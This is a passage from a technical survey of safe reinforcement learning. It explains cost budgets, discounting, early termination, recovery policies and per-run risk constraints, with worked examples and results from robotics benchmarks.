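The velocity tasks were much easier than navigation. PPO-Lagrangian incurred 98% less cost than PPO and earned 45% less reward. Ji and colleagues attribute navigation's greater difficulty to its randomness.

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) has an explicit setting for whether obstacles are passable ("trespassable") or solid ("non-trespassable"). It also adds "ghosts", danger zones of either type that slowly follow the robot. A robot can stay safe by stopping just outside a fixed hazard zone, but a ghost may catch up with a robot that stops.

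GUARD's larger change is to set the target cost to zero. With a zero budget, many of the distinctions above no longer matter, and Policies A and B would both fail. The expected number of unsafe steps is zero only if the risk is zero, and discounting cannot turn a positive total into zero.

None of the algorithms eliminated unsafe steps in GUARD's main navigation tests. With a point robot and eight hazards, unconstrained TRPO averaged 7.5 unsafe steps per episode, CPO 3.2 and TRPO-Lagrangian 2.5, with almost no loss of return. With the ant, CPO was no safer than TRPO (8.1 against 8.0). TRPO-Lagrangian reduced the ant's unsafe steps to 2.8 but lost about 40% of the return. Zhao and colleagues averaged each result over only two training runs.

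Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, found the same difficulty when balancing a pole on a cart. With a budget of zero (d = 0), CPO and both Lagrangian methods failed to improve their policies and still incurred costs. Zhang and colleagues explain that a single mistake among thousands of steps breaks the constraint, and that the total cost does not identify which action was at fault. The multiplier update λ + αC also can never lower λ when d = 0, so each violation during training permanently increases the penalty for later ones.

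### Careful episodes can pay for careless ones

A positive budget limits the average cost across episodes. In Safety Gym's experiments, the point and car robots collected 30 episodes, or 30,000 steps, between policy updates. If a car spent 750 steps stuck in a hazard zone in one episode and avoided every hazard in the other 29, its average cost would equal the limit of 25, so the multiplier would not change.

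This can happen even if the agent never chooses at random between a safe and a risky plan. Because the layouts vary, an agent may stay under the budget in easy layouts, where the hazards are out of its way, and exceed it in crowded ones, while still meeting it on average. A user who faces only crowded layouts would then see costs well above the budget.

A limit d on the average total cost per episode still gives some protection against very long violations. Costs are never negative, so the probability of at least k unsafe steps is at most d/k (Markov's inequality). With a budget of 25, at most 10% of episodes can have 250 or more unsafe steps. A designer who needs a stronger guarantee has to constrain something else, such as the probability of a high total or the average cost of the worst episodes, both of which Ray and colleagues mention.

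The cost rate has the same weakness over the course of training. A policy that alternates between 0 and 50 unsafe steps per episode has the same rate as one that always has 25. Ray and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a much longer training run can "average away" harm done early on.

### Discounting shrinks late violations

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a cost incurred at step 500 has a weight of about 0.007, so even a long violation can count for little if it comes late. A car that avoids every hazard for 500 steps and then spends the remaining 500 inside one has a discounted cost of 0.65, less than that of a single unsafe step at the start.

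Discounting can therefore reverse the ranking of two policies solely because of when they incur their costs. If policy A enters its zone at step 500 and policy B enters its zone at the start, their discounted costs are about 0.012 and 1. Without discounting, A's cost is twice B's.

The main works differ in what they add up, and some define the constraint in one way and report results in another.

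| Work | Cost in the definition | Cost in the reported results | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achiam and colleagues (CPO) | Discounted, γ = 0.995 | Total cost, mostly with the safety margin added | 0.1 to 10 |
| Ray and colleagues (Safety Gym) | Undiscounted | Undiscounted | 25 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Discounted, γ = 0.99, in every visited state | Share of unsafe steps | 0.1 |
| Ji and colleagues (Safety-Gymnasium) | Discounted | Total per episode | 25 |
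| Zhao and colleagues (GUARD) | Discounted, γ = 0.99 | Total per episode | 0 |

The Safety-Gymnasium results only make sense as undiscounted totals. Unconstrained PPO reaches a cost of about 830 in one of Doggo's tasks, 33 times the limit of 25, whereas an indicator cost discounted at 0.99 cannot total more than 100. If the limit applied to costs discounted at that rate, a car could meet it while spending a quarter of every episode in hazard zones, spread evenly, which is ten times as long as the undiscounted limit allows.

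Discounting keeps the sum finite in a task with no end and makes the effects of an action easier to estimate. When Achiam and colleagues estimated cost advantages for their more complex robots without extra discounting, they overestimated the effect of policy changes on cost, and the algorithm took unsafe steps.

Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem with late violations by applying their limit again in every state the agent visits. A violation that is certain to happen 500 steps ahead has a discounted cost of about 0.007, which is within the limit of 0.1. That cost exceeds the limit once the violation is fewer than about 229 steps away, which should leave the agent time to avoid it.

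### When a budget is the right constraint

Ray and colleagues defend the cost rate partly by arguing that equal sums of costs "typically correspond to equal amounts of safety risk", though whether they do depends on how the harm arises.

Suppose each step in a zone carries an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of injury. Policy A then injures someone in about 0.2% of episodes and policy B in 0.1%, in proportion to their expected costs of 2 and 1. The designer should limit time in the zone in this case, even though B enters ten times as often. If the harm instead happens on entry, as when a robot breaks a vase at first touch, B does ten times as much damage as A, and the designer should limit the number of entries or the risk. A cost for every step of contact would keep rising after the vase had broken.

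Zhang and colleagues similarly consider a budget for the whole episode suitable for limiting total energy consumption or the overuse of resources, but consider a limit at every step essential for preventing accidents and damage.

Averaging over episodes is also reasonable for some of these quantities. If a company wants to limit its delivery fleet's total emissions, a clean trip offsets a dirty one. Discounting would be a mistake here, because a kilogram emitted at the end of a trip pollutes as much as one emitted at the start.

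## 2020 to 2021: ending the episode at the first violation

In Safety Gym the agent continues after a violation, but several methods from the next two years went back to treating unsafe states as failure states. Some assumed that every violation ends the episode, and one deliberately ended training episodes at a violation. Ending the episode makes risk easy to estimate and saves the time the agent would otherwise spend in unsafe states, but it changes the task if the agent could have left the unsafe state and continued.

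### Recovery RL

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot learning to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. If the robot knocks the carton over, someone has to wipe up the milk and put the carton back before learning can continue. The paper therefore assumes that a violation ends the episode.

Their method trains a safety critic, a network that estimates the risk of taking action a in state s and then following the current policy. The learning target is:

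Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ Q(s′, a′)

Here c is 1 if s violates the constraint and 0 otherwise, and γ is a discount factor for risk. The factor (1 − c) removes all terms after the first violation, so with γ = 1, Q is the probability of a violation, by the same argument as in Geibel and Wysotzki's 2005 proof. Without that factor, Q would be the expected number of unsafe steps.

The agent has two policies, a task policy trained to maximize reward and a recovery policy trained to minimize Q. Whenever the task policy proposes an action whose Q is above a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. The recovery policy starts from states that are still safe and steers away from a likely violation. Despite its name, it doesn't learn to leave an unsafe state, because the episode ends when the agent enters one.

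The task policy learns from each override as if its own proposed action had led to the outcome. Without this relabeling, it rarely completed its task in tests. The critic and the recovery policy start with recorded examples of violations, such as runs where the experimenters steered the agent into the nearest obstacle.

Thananjeyan and colleagues measured the ratio of task successes to violations. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in six simulated tasks, and 3 times that of the next best method on a physical surgical robot. They ran each algorithm three times on the robot. They left violations that "may not be catastrophic" to future work.

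### Advantage-based intervention

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, introduced SAILR, an algorithm that represents termination with two special states. An agent that leaves the safe states first enters a state with a cost of 1, then moves at the next step to an absorbing state with no cost or reward. As in Geibel and Wysotzki's construction, a limit on average cost is then a limit on risk, apart from discounting. This requires that the agent can never return from an unsafe state to a safe one, so it doesn't fit a hazard zone that a car can drive through.

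SAILR also has a backup policy that can override the agent, but the rule for overriding compares two risks:

override if Q(s, a) − Q(s, backup) > η

Suppose the backup policy has a 30% risk of failure in some state, and the agent proposes an action with a 32% risk. A rule that blocks every action with a risk above 10% would block this action even though the backup is hardly safer. With η = 0.05, SAILR allows it because its risk is only 2 percentage points higher than the backup's.

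Termination here also removes the need for a separate constraint. When the backup takes over, the agent's training data record a reward of −1 and a move to another absorbing state. The agent therefore faces an ordinary MDP, and any standard algorithm can train it.

Wagener and colleagues proved guarantees for the learned policy after the backup is removed. If the agent's return in the modified task is within ε of the best possible, and the backup's risk estimates are accurate, then:

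- its risk exceeds the backup's by at most η/(1 − γ) + ε
- its return falls short of any comparison policy's by at most 2P/(1 − γ) + ε, where P is the probability that the comparison policy would trigger an override

With γ = 0.99, an η of 0.0005 permits up to 5 percentage points of extra risk, while the η of 0.05 in the example gives no guarantee. A P of 1% can reduce the return by up to 2 units, out of a maximum of 100. In simulated robot tasks, SAILR had far fewer unsafe training runs than standard constrained methods and still learned to perform well.

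The guarantees also require that every state have at least one action that doesn't trigger an override. Otherwise, the best policy may still enter the penalized states under any finite penalty, because rewards earned beforehand can offset the penalty.

### The early-terminated MDP

In *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) turned termination into a general method for solving CMDPs. They argued that people tend to stop at once when they meet danger, and rarely practice acting safely while in it. An ideal policy never breaks the constraint, so in their view the agent doesn't need to learn what to do after breaking it.

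Their construction converts a CMDP with a budget d and episodes of H steps into an MDP without a constraint:

1. Add to the state the total cost so far, b.
2. As long as b ≤ d, leave the rewards and transitions unchanged.
3. When b exceeds d, give the agent a termination reward rₑ and move it to an absorbing end state.

If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the episode ends at the third unsafe step with a budget of 2 and at the first with a budget of 0.

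Proposition 1 states that if rₑ is low enough, the best policy in the early-terminated MDP is also the best policy in the original CMDP. The proof compares policies that stay within the budget with policies that exceed it. A policy that stays within the budget never triggers termination, so it earns the same return in both problems. A policy that exceeds the budget at step h earns at most the rewards up to that step, plus rₑ. The best achievable value is therefore the larger of:

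- the highest return of any policy within the budget
- the highest value of r₁ + … + r_h + rₑ for any policy that exceeds it

Lowering rₑ reduces only the second quantity. Once that quantity is below the first, the best policy overall is the best one within the budget, which solves the CMDP.

The proposition has no explicit threshold for rₑ, but a sufficient one is easy to derive when each reward is between 0 and 1. A policy that exceeds the budget can collect at most H before termination, so its value is at most H + rₑ, while a policy within the budget has a value of at least 0. If some policy can meet the budget, any rₑ below −H is therefore low enough, for example −1,001 in a 1,000-step task. If the designer knows a policy that meets the budget in that task and has a value of 800, any rₑ below −200 is enough.

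Sun and colleagues used much milder values of rₑ in their experiments, −10 in a maze and −1 elsewhere. They found that lower values made the agent more cautious, which reduced both cost and reward. In the exact problem, lowering rₑ beyond the sufficient value changes nothing. But an agent that is still exploring will sometimes break the constraint by accident, and a larger penalty then pushes it further from the boundary.

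### Where the equivalence fails

The proof assumes deterministic transitions and limits the cost of each run, whereas a CMDP limits the average cost over runs. The two limits are the same if the environment and the policy are both deterministic, because every run from the same starting state is then identical.

The average-budget problem and its early-terminated version can have different best policies when random policies are allowed. In the earlier example, the shortcut has 20 unsafe steps and the detour has none. Under an average budget of 10, the best policy takes each route half the time and earns 90. The early-terminated version ends every shortcut trip at the eleventh unsafe step, so with a low enough rₑ, the agent always takes the detour and earns 80.

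Random transitions can also change the best policy. Suppose a car makes trips of 100 steps, with an average budget of 1 unsafe step per trip. A dry road gives a reward of 0.8 per step, for a return of 80. An icy road gives 0.9 per step, for a return of 90, but on 10% of trips the car skids at the start and spends its first five steps in a hazard zone before continuing normally. The icy road averages 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 unsafe steps per trip. It is the best choice in the CMDP because it meets the budget and has the higher return.

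In the early-terminated version, a trip with a skid ends at the second unsafe step, after a single reward of 0.9. With rₑ = −101, the value of the icy road is:

0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × (0.9 − 101) ≈ 71

The dry road is still worth 80, so termination reverses the choice. A penalty milder than about −10.9 would preserve the original choice, but the designer would have to know the probability of a skid to find that threshold, and a constraint is supposed to make such tuning unnecessary.

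If the environment is random enough, every policy may exceed the budget on some runs. A very low rₑ then makes the agent minimize its chance of exceeding the budget and largely ignore reward. Later methods that track the remaining budget address limits on individual runs more directly.

Sun and colleagues also proved that termination can save training data. They compared regret, the total reward an agent loses while learning, measured against the best policy. In the worst case, regret without termination is larger by a factor of at least:

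|S| / (|S| − |S_c| + 1)

|S| is the number of states and |S_c| the number of unsafe ones. With 256 states, of which 64 are unsafe, the factor is about 1.3, so the guaranteed saving is large only if most states are unsafe. The calculation leaves out the extra saving from shorter episodes.

This result assumes that the unsafe states are already absorbing in the original task and that the first violation ends the episode. If a car can cross a hazard zone and has a positive budget, the best route may go through the zone. An agent that never explores the zone cannot find that route.

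### Results in mazes and driving tasks

Sun and colleagues tested their method in a maze with a side length of 16. The agent starts in the center and has 32 steps to reach a goal on the right edge without touching lava. It receives a reward of 30 for each step at the goal and −0.1 for every other step. They combined termination with TD3, a standard algorithm that learns from stored experience, and added a small memory network that summarizes the last few steps.

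| Method | Successes, easy maze | Successes, hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 2/10 | 2/10 |
| CPO | 4/10 | 0/10 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3/10 | 1/10 |
| Early termination with memory | 10/10 | 8/10 |

The new method clearly did best, but the table doesn't isolate the effect of termination, because CPO and PPO-Lagrangian use a different kind of learning algorithm and none of the baselines has the memory network.

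The tests with a positive budget are more relevant to hazard zones. They include the Goal task with a point robot (budget 25) and a car (budget 50), and a gathering task with a budget of 0.1 bombs per episode. Sun and colleagues treated all three as zero-budget tasks, so any cost ended the episode. Their method still achieved the best combination of high reward and low cost on all three.

The car experiments also included the version that follows the theory, in which the agent observes its remaining budget and time. The zero-budget version had a lower cost and a higher reward. So ignoring the budget can work better in practice than using it, at least when the agent can reach its goals without entering a hazard zone.

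They also describe a case where this shortcut must fail. An agent starts inside a closed ring of unsafe states and has to get out to complete the task. A budget of 1 lets it cross the ring once, but with a zero budget every attempt ends at the ring, so the agent never learns how to behave outside.

Termination helped most in tasks where a violation prevents further useful activity. Three simulated robots (a hopper, a walker and a humanoid) learned to move forward when a fall ended the episode. Neither TD3 nor the version with memory learned to do so when episodes continued after a fall. A fallen robot can generate a lot of data that has little to do with walking.

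### What the agent no longer experiences

An agent whose episodes end at the edge of a hazard zone collects no data on how to get out of one. If another vehicle later pushes the agent into the zone, it has to act in states it has never practiced in. The missing data matters little if the violation is an explosion, but much more if the agent could leave the zone in a few steps.

Termination also reduces the variety of safe states that the agent sees. Sun and colleagues plotted where a randomly moving agent goes in a maze with lava. The agent spread over much of the maze when it could pass through the lava, but stayed in a much smaller area around the start when lava ended the episode. They call this problem limited state visitation and added the memory network to help the agent generalize to unfamiliar states. The network greatly improved learning when every episode began at the same point.

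### The incentive to end an episode early

An agent that loses reward at every step may do better by failing immediately. The maze has this problem because the agent loses 0.1 per step until it finds the goal. The table compares wandering safely for all 32 steps with entering the lava at the fifth step, ignoring discounting.

| Behavior | rₑ = 0 | rₑ = −1 | rₑ = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wander for 32 steps | −3.2 | −3.2 | −3.2 |
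| Enter lava at step 5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −10.5 |

With no termination penalty, an agent that has not yet found the goal does better by entering the lava. A penalty of 1, the value used in the other tasks, would not change that, but the penalty of 10 removes the incentive. An agent that knows the way to the goal has no incentive to enter the lava, because it can earn 30 per step at the goal. The danger is therefore greatest early in training.

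The same effect appears in robotics. In *Reactive Stepping for Humanoid Robots using Reinforcement Learning*, Duburcq, Schramm and colleagues (2022) trained a controller that keeps a wearable walking robot upright after a push. They ended training episodes if, for example, the robot's pelvis dropped too low or its feet came too close together. They warn that the agent tends to end the episode on purpose unless all rewards are positive.

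Duburcq and colleagues ended the episode for only some undesirable events. A joint could reach its mechanical stop as long as it didn't hit the stop too fast. Forbidding any contact with the stop would have made it harder for the robot to avoid falling, which was the more important goal.

### When a person stops the robot

A human supervisor who presses an emergency stop also ends an episode, and the designer has to decide whether the learner should treat this as termination or truncation. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, studied this choice while improving an existing policy. Their method gives a reward of −1 when the supervisor intervenes and otherwise encourages the agent to stay close to the original policy. The learning target after an intervention is:

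- with termination: −1
- with truncation: −1 + γV(s′)

Suppose γ = 0.99, V(s′) = 50 and the step's only reward is a penalty of 1 for an intervention. Without an intervention, the target would be 49.5. Truncation lowers it by the intended 1, but termination lowers it by 50.5.

To isolate this effect, Pronovost and colleagues removed the −1 reward and trained a simulated lunar lander with termination alone. The agent learned to avoid interventions above all else, and its success rate fell sharply, although it had no new reward to pursue and so should have kept its original policy. They recommend truncation, because an intervention should influence the agent's behavior without changing how the environment works.

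After truncation, it is still unknown what would have happened if the episode had continued. In another test, the supervisor sometimes intervened without cause. The lander's success rate fell from 99% with no false alarms to 85% when an episode had a 95% chance of one, and to 61% at a 99% chance. Missed interventions did much less harm, and the success rate was 95% even when the supervisor missed 99% of them. All of these tests used simulated supervisors, and the experiment with termination alone used only the lander.

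### Stopping before the violation

Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, use an emergency stop to end the episode before a violation occurs. They contrast this with the early-terminated MDP, where the episode ends only after the agent breaks the constraint. Their formulation, generalized safe exploration, requires the cost at every step to stay below a known threshold, which may change over time.

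The agent estimates the cost of each action, along with a margin of error that holds with high probability. It may take an action only if the estimate plus the margin is within the threshold. With a threshold of 0.1 and an estimate of 0.05, the agent may take the action if the margin is 0.03, but not if it is 0.1. If no action in the next state qualifies, the agent stops and returns to its starting state.

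The algorithm penalizes the action that led to this dead end by k/Γ, where k is a constant and Γ is the smallest margin of error among the available actions. With k = 1, the penalty is 10 when the margin is 0.1 and 100 when it is 0.01. Early in training, many stops are unnecessary because the agent is only uncertain, so the penalty is mild. The algorithm recalculates the penalties in its stored data as its estimates improve.

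Wachi and colleagues report no violations in a grid world or in Safety Gym, even during training. However, the method depends on an emergency stop that works in every state and on costs regular enough to predict. They acknowledge that stops can be expensive if a person has to intervene each time. Their formulation also excludes the usual CMDP with a limit on average cost.

### Continuing under a recovery policy

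A designer can also let the episode continue after the agent leaves a safe region and end it early only for an actual failure. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) does this for walking robots. Its safe region is the set of poses close to upright standing. When a robot leaves this region, a separate recovery policy takes control and tries to bring it back. The episode ends early only if the robot falls.

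Recovery RL's switch depends on a learned estimate of risk, whereas this one depends on a boundary that the designer sets. The recovery policy acts often, which creates a problem for PPO, because PPO assumes that the agent itself chose the actions in its training data. SafeExplorer makes three changes:

1. It leaves the recovery policy's actions out of the main policy update but still counts the rewards that follow.
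2. It calculates the value of a recovery from its outcome. If the robot returns to the safe region after k steps, the value is γᵏ times the value of the state it returns to. If the robot falls, the value is just the discounted penalty for falling.
3. It trains the agent to imitate the recovery policy, but only in recoveries that succeeded.

With γ = 0.99, a ten-step recovery that ends in a state with a value of 100 has a value of about 90. Leaving the region therefore reduces the agent's return by about 10, because recovery earns no task reward and delays later rewards. If leaving the region ended the episode, the agent would lose all 100.

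The table shows the number of falls during training, averaged over ten runs per robot. The Recovery RL row is for a version that Daneshmand and colleagues adapted to PPO, so it isn't a direct test of the original.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| Recovery RL, adapted | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 |
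| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |

SafeExplorer had 255, 43 and 21 times fewer falls than PPO on the three robots, with equal or higher reward. Its advantage over the constrained methods was less consistent. CPO had about as few falls as SafeExplorer on the first two robots but earned less reward. On Go1, a model of a real four-legged robot, CPO averaged 0.96 falls per episode, although the limit was 0.05.

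These figures leave out the falls that occurred while training the recovery policy. Including them reduces the advantage over PPO to about 21 times on HalfCheetah, 2 times on Ant and 2.8 times on Go1. The experiments were all in simulation. The method also needs a reasonably good recovery policy. With poor ones, a two-legged walker fell about three times as often as with PPO alone and failed to learn the task.

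## From 2022: limits on each run instead of the average

An average budget allows safer episodes to offset less safe ones, and ending an episode at a violation removes everything that would have followed. A designer can avoid both effects by setting limits on individual runs while letting them continue after a violation. The limit can apply to risk, the probability that a run contains any violation, or to the total cost of every run.

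A risk limit of 5% allows a car to spend 1 run in 20 entirely inside a hazard zone. A limit of 10 unsafe steps in every run prevents such long stays but lets the car enter the zone on every run.

### The union bound

The usual substitute for risk, the expected number of unsafe steps E[N], is never smaller than the risk. To see why, let pₜ be the probability that the agent is in an unsafe state at step t of a run with T steps. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, a rule known as the union bound or Boole's inequality:

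risk = P(unsafe at step 1, or 2, … or T) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T = E[N]

The sum equals E[N] because step t adds 1 to N, the number of unsafe steps, with probability pₜ. It exceeds the risk when some runs have more than one unsafe step. Suppose the probabilities in a three-step run are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.04, which add up to 0.11. If no run has more than one unsafe step, the risk is also 0.11. If every run that is unsafe at step 1 or 3 is also unsafe at step 2, the risk is only 0.05.

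A designer who wants a risk of at most ω can therefore require E[N] ≤ ω. This keeps the risk within the limit, but it is overcautious when violations last long. Policy A from the comparison of frequency and duration, which enters a zone in 10% of episodes and stays for 20 steps, exactly meets a risk limit of 0.1. Its expected cost is 2, however, and it would have to cut its risk to 0.5% to satisfy E[N] ≤ 0.1 with stays of the same length. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, note that such approximations are especially conservative over long horizons.

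Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) used this substitute in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* to learn policies with a guaranteed risk limit. They required the average share of steps that the agent spends in safe states to be at least 1 − ω/T, which is the same as E[N] ≤ ω. With ω = 0.05 and 1,000 steps, the required share is 99.995%. A required share of 1 − ω would allow a policy that spends 50 of those steps in a hazard zone on every run, although its risk is 100%.

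The stricter problem has a solution if some policy has a risk of at most ω/T, because such a policy satisfies the constraint even if its violations last for the whole run. In the example, ω/T is 0.005%. Paternain and colleagues point out that such a policy may not exist.

For tasks that never end, they discounted the cost. A violation at step k or earlier is weighted by at least γᵏ, so a limit of ωγᵏ on the discounted number of unsafe steps keeps the risk of a violation by step k within ω. The guarantee does not extend past step k. With γ = 0.99 and ω = 0.05, the limit is 0.018 for k = 100 and 0.0003 for k = 500. Extending the guarantee to later steps therefore makes the constraint much stricter about early violations.

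### How much reward the substitute costs

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, proved limits on the reward an agent can lose this way. Let J_risk be the best return with a risk of at most ω, and J_sum the best return with E[N] ≤ ω. Then:

J_sum ≤ J_risk ≤ J_sum + λω(T − 1)/T

Here λ is the optimal multiplier for the substitute constraint, which measures how much return the agent gains when the designer allows a larger share of unsafe steps. The left inequality holds because every policy that meets the substitute also meets the risk limit. The right inequality holds because a policy with a risk of at most ω spends at most a share ω of its time in unsafe states, even if all its violations last for the whole run. Raising the allowed share from ω/T to ω would therefore admit every such policy, and the multiplier limits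 how much return that change can add.

Suppose each trip in the earlier example of a shortcut and a detour has 100 steps. The shortcut has a return of 100 and 20 unsafe steps, and the detour has a return of 80 and none. With a risk limit of 10%, the best policy takes the shortcut on 10% of trips and has an expected return of 82. With E[N] ≤ 0.1, it can take the shortcut on only 0.5% of trips, and its expected return is 80.1. The multiplier is 100, because each extra percentage point of unsafe time adds 1 unit of return. The theorem then places J_risk between 80.1 and 90. The true value, 82, is close to the lower end, so the theorem can greatly overstate the loss.

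Chen and colleagues also derived a formula for how the probability of a safe run changes with the policy's parameters, which lets standard gradient methods constrain risk directly. They tested it on a simulated lunar lander. The goal was to keep its speed below 0.9 throughout the descent in 95% of runs. Going too fast is unsafe but doesn't have to end the episode, since the lander can slow down again.

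| Constraint | Runs with no speed violation |
|---|---|
| None | 84.3% |
| Cumulative cost | 89.0% |
| Risk, basic method | 93.3% |
| Risk, lower-variance method | 95.3% |

The lower-variance method also earned nearly as much as the unconstrained lander. A policy that satisfied E[N] ≤ 0.05 would have been safe in at least 95% of runs, so the lower figure for cumulative cost must come from imperfect learning or a looser limit, not from the union bound. In Safety Gym's Goal task with the car, the risk constraint gave a return of 14.62 and a safety score of 99%, compared with 7.85 and 89% for the cumulative constraint, whose results varied widely.

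Constraining risk directly gives noisy feedback, because whether a run is safe depends on all its steps, so a single outcome is weak evidence about any one action. In *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Paternain (2024) proposed a compromise that counts unsafe windows of consecutive steps, where a window is unsafe if any of its steps is. Windows of one step give the cumulative constraint, and a single window as long as the run gives the risk constraint. Keeping the expected number of unsafe windows at or below ω always keeps the risk at or below ω, by the union bound.

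A medium-sized window can still be stricter than either extreme. If a 100-step run is unsafe from step 41 to step 60, 20 of the 100 one-step windows are unsafe, as is the single 100-step window, but so are all 50 of the 51-step windows. Chen and Paternain's algorithm avoids this extra strictness by adjusting the multiplier according to the share of fully safe runs and using the windows only to reward the agent at each step. In their tests with simulated balls and cars, medium-sized windows used this way gave a better trade-off between return and safety than either extreme.

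### Discounting and tests on robots

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extended the union-bound approach to discounted costs and tried it on real robots. Their cost has two values:

- 1 − ω/T for an unsafe step
- −ω/T for a safe step

The expected total must be at most zero. Without discounting, this total is N − ω, so the constraint is again E[N] ≤ ω. With discounting, the agent collects most of its credit early in the run, when it has the greatest weight, while a late violation weighs little. Mestres and colleagues proved that the risk is then at most κω, where κ is the average of 1/γᵏ over all steps k of the run, counted from 0:

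κ = (1 + γ⁻¹ + γ⁻² + … + γ^−(T−1)) / T

Their humanoid robot made 50 decisions per second in 10-second episodes, so T = 500. At this length, κ is about 1.3 with γ = 0.999 and about 30 with γ = 0.99. A risk limit of 1% would guarantee a risk of at most 1.3% with γ = 0.999, but only 30% with γ = 0.99. To restore the original limit, the designer can divide ω/T by κ in both cost values. The discounted number of unsafe steps must then be at most ωγ^(T−1), which is Paternain and colleagues' limit for a guarantee up to the last step.

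In practice, Mestres and colleagues used a smoother cost, under which the robot gets more credit the further it stays from the boundary of the safe set. They trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk, squat and crawl, and a small Crazyflie drone to fly between targets among moving obstacles. When walking, for instance, the humanoid had to keep its base at least 0.67 meters above the ground. Their algorithm keeps each policy update as close as possible to the one that would most improve reward, subject to a condition that keeps the constraint satisfied or reduces the violation.

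Risk was estimated as the share of episodes with at least one violation. In simulation, the algorithm had far fewer such episodes than plain PPO, with similar reward. On the squatting task, it was safer than CPO and PPO-Lagrangian and earned more reward than CPO. PPO with a fixed penalty did about as well, but only when the penalty was well chosen, and the right value differed from task to task. The policies then ran on the physical robots without further training, and the drone avoided its obstacles.

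These tests constrained the cumulative cost rather than the risk itself. Mestres and colleagues had extended their theory to constrain risk directly, but found that doing so tended to stall learning, possibly because the feedback is sparse. They acknowledge that the experiments do not meet some of the theory's assumptions and that the guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed.

### One bit of memory makes the cost exact

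An agent can avoid the union bound's overcounting with the flag described earlier, which records whether a violation has already happened. Schmid and colleagues add it to the state as a number b, which is 1 as long as the run has been safe and 0 from the first violation on:

b′ = b if the next state is safe, and 0 otherwise

The expected value of b at the end of the run is the probability that the run is safe. The equivalent cost is b − b′, which is 1 when the run first enters an unsafe state and 0 at every other step. The table shows a run that starts in a safe state and enters a hazard zone twice.

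| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | safe | unsafe | unsafe | safe | unsafe | |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Cost per unsafe step | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| First-entry cost | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each run has a total cost of 1 or 0, as in Geibel and Wysotzki's proof, so the average cost is exactly the risk. Here, however, the episode continues after an unsafe state. The memory at most doubles the number of states.

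With b in the state, the problem becomes an ordinary CMDP. For a given multiplier λ, the controller receives a bonus of λ if it finishes with b = 1, and standard methods can find the best policy by working backward from the last step. Schmid and colleagues then search for the smallest λ that makes the policy safe enough. They show that the best policy overall picks one of two deterministic policies at random before the run and follows it throughout. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024) uses the same bit but solves the problem with linear programming.

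### No reason to leave

The first-entry cost has a serious defect when episodes continue after a violation. Because b then stays at 0, the agent can incur no further cost, and only reward matters. Suppose a car has slid into a hazard zone, and driving out would reduce its reward by 2. With a cost of 1 for every unsafe step and a multiplier of 0.5, staying for 50 steps would add a penalty of 25, so the car would leave. With the first-entry cost, it would stay, whatever the multiplier. Geibel and Wysotzki had used the same reasoning to justify ending the feed tank's run at the first violation.

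The agent may also enter an unsafe state on purpose to escape a difficult task. Schmid and colleagues call the resulting policies "controversial" for many applications, because the controller may favor a violation when every safe action earns little. Suppose 10% of a car's trips meet heavy traffic, where driving safely earns 20 and driving through a hazard zone earns 90. The other trips earn 80 without a violation. With a risk limit of 10%, the best policy drives through the zone on every trip with heavy traffic and raises the average return from 74 to 81. These deliberate violations use up the whole risk limit, so any accidental violation on another trip would exceed it.

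*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) removes this incentive by optimizing performance only over safe runs. Its example is a crashed quadcopter, whose battery use no longer matters. This works for a crash, but because the objective excludes unsafe runs, it still doesn't reward a car for leaving a hazard zone. To limit duration as well, a designer needs a second constraint on the number of unsafe steps.

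### A budget for every run

If every unsafe step uses up part of a fixed allowance, the agent has a reason to leave early. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, require the total cost to stay within the budget with probability 1, which they call "almost surely". Sauté is short for "safety augmented". The method makes the remaining budget η part of the state, starting at η = d, and updates it after each step:

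η′ = (η − c)/γ

Dividing by γ accounts for discounting. Later costs count for less in the discounted total, so the same remaining allowance covers more of them. Suppose the budget is d = 2, the discount factor is γ = 0.9, and the agent is in an unsafe state at the first and third steps.

| Step | η before | Cost | η after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | (2 − 1)/0.9 = 1.11 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 0 | 1.11/0.9 = 1.23 |
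| 3 | 1.23 | 1 | (1.23 − 1)/0.9 = 0.26 |

The discounted cost so far is 1 + 0.81 = 1.81, which is within the budget. Another unsafe step would bring η to about −0.82 and the total to 2.54. Costs are never negative, so once η falls below zero, it stays there. Keeping η at zero or above throughout the run is therefore the same as keeping the final total within d.

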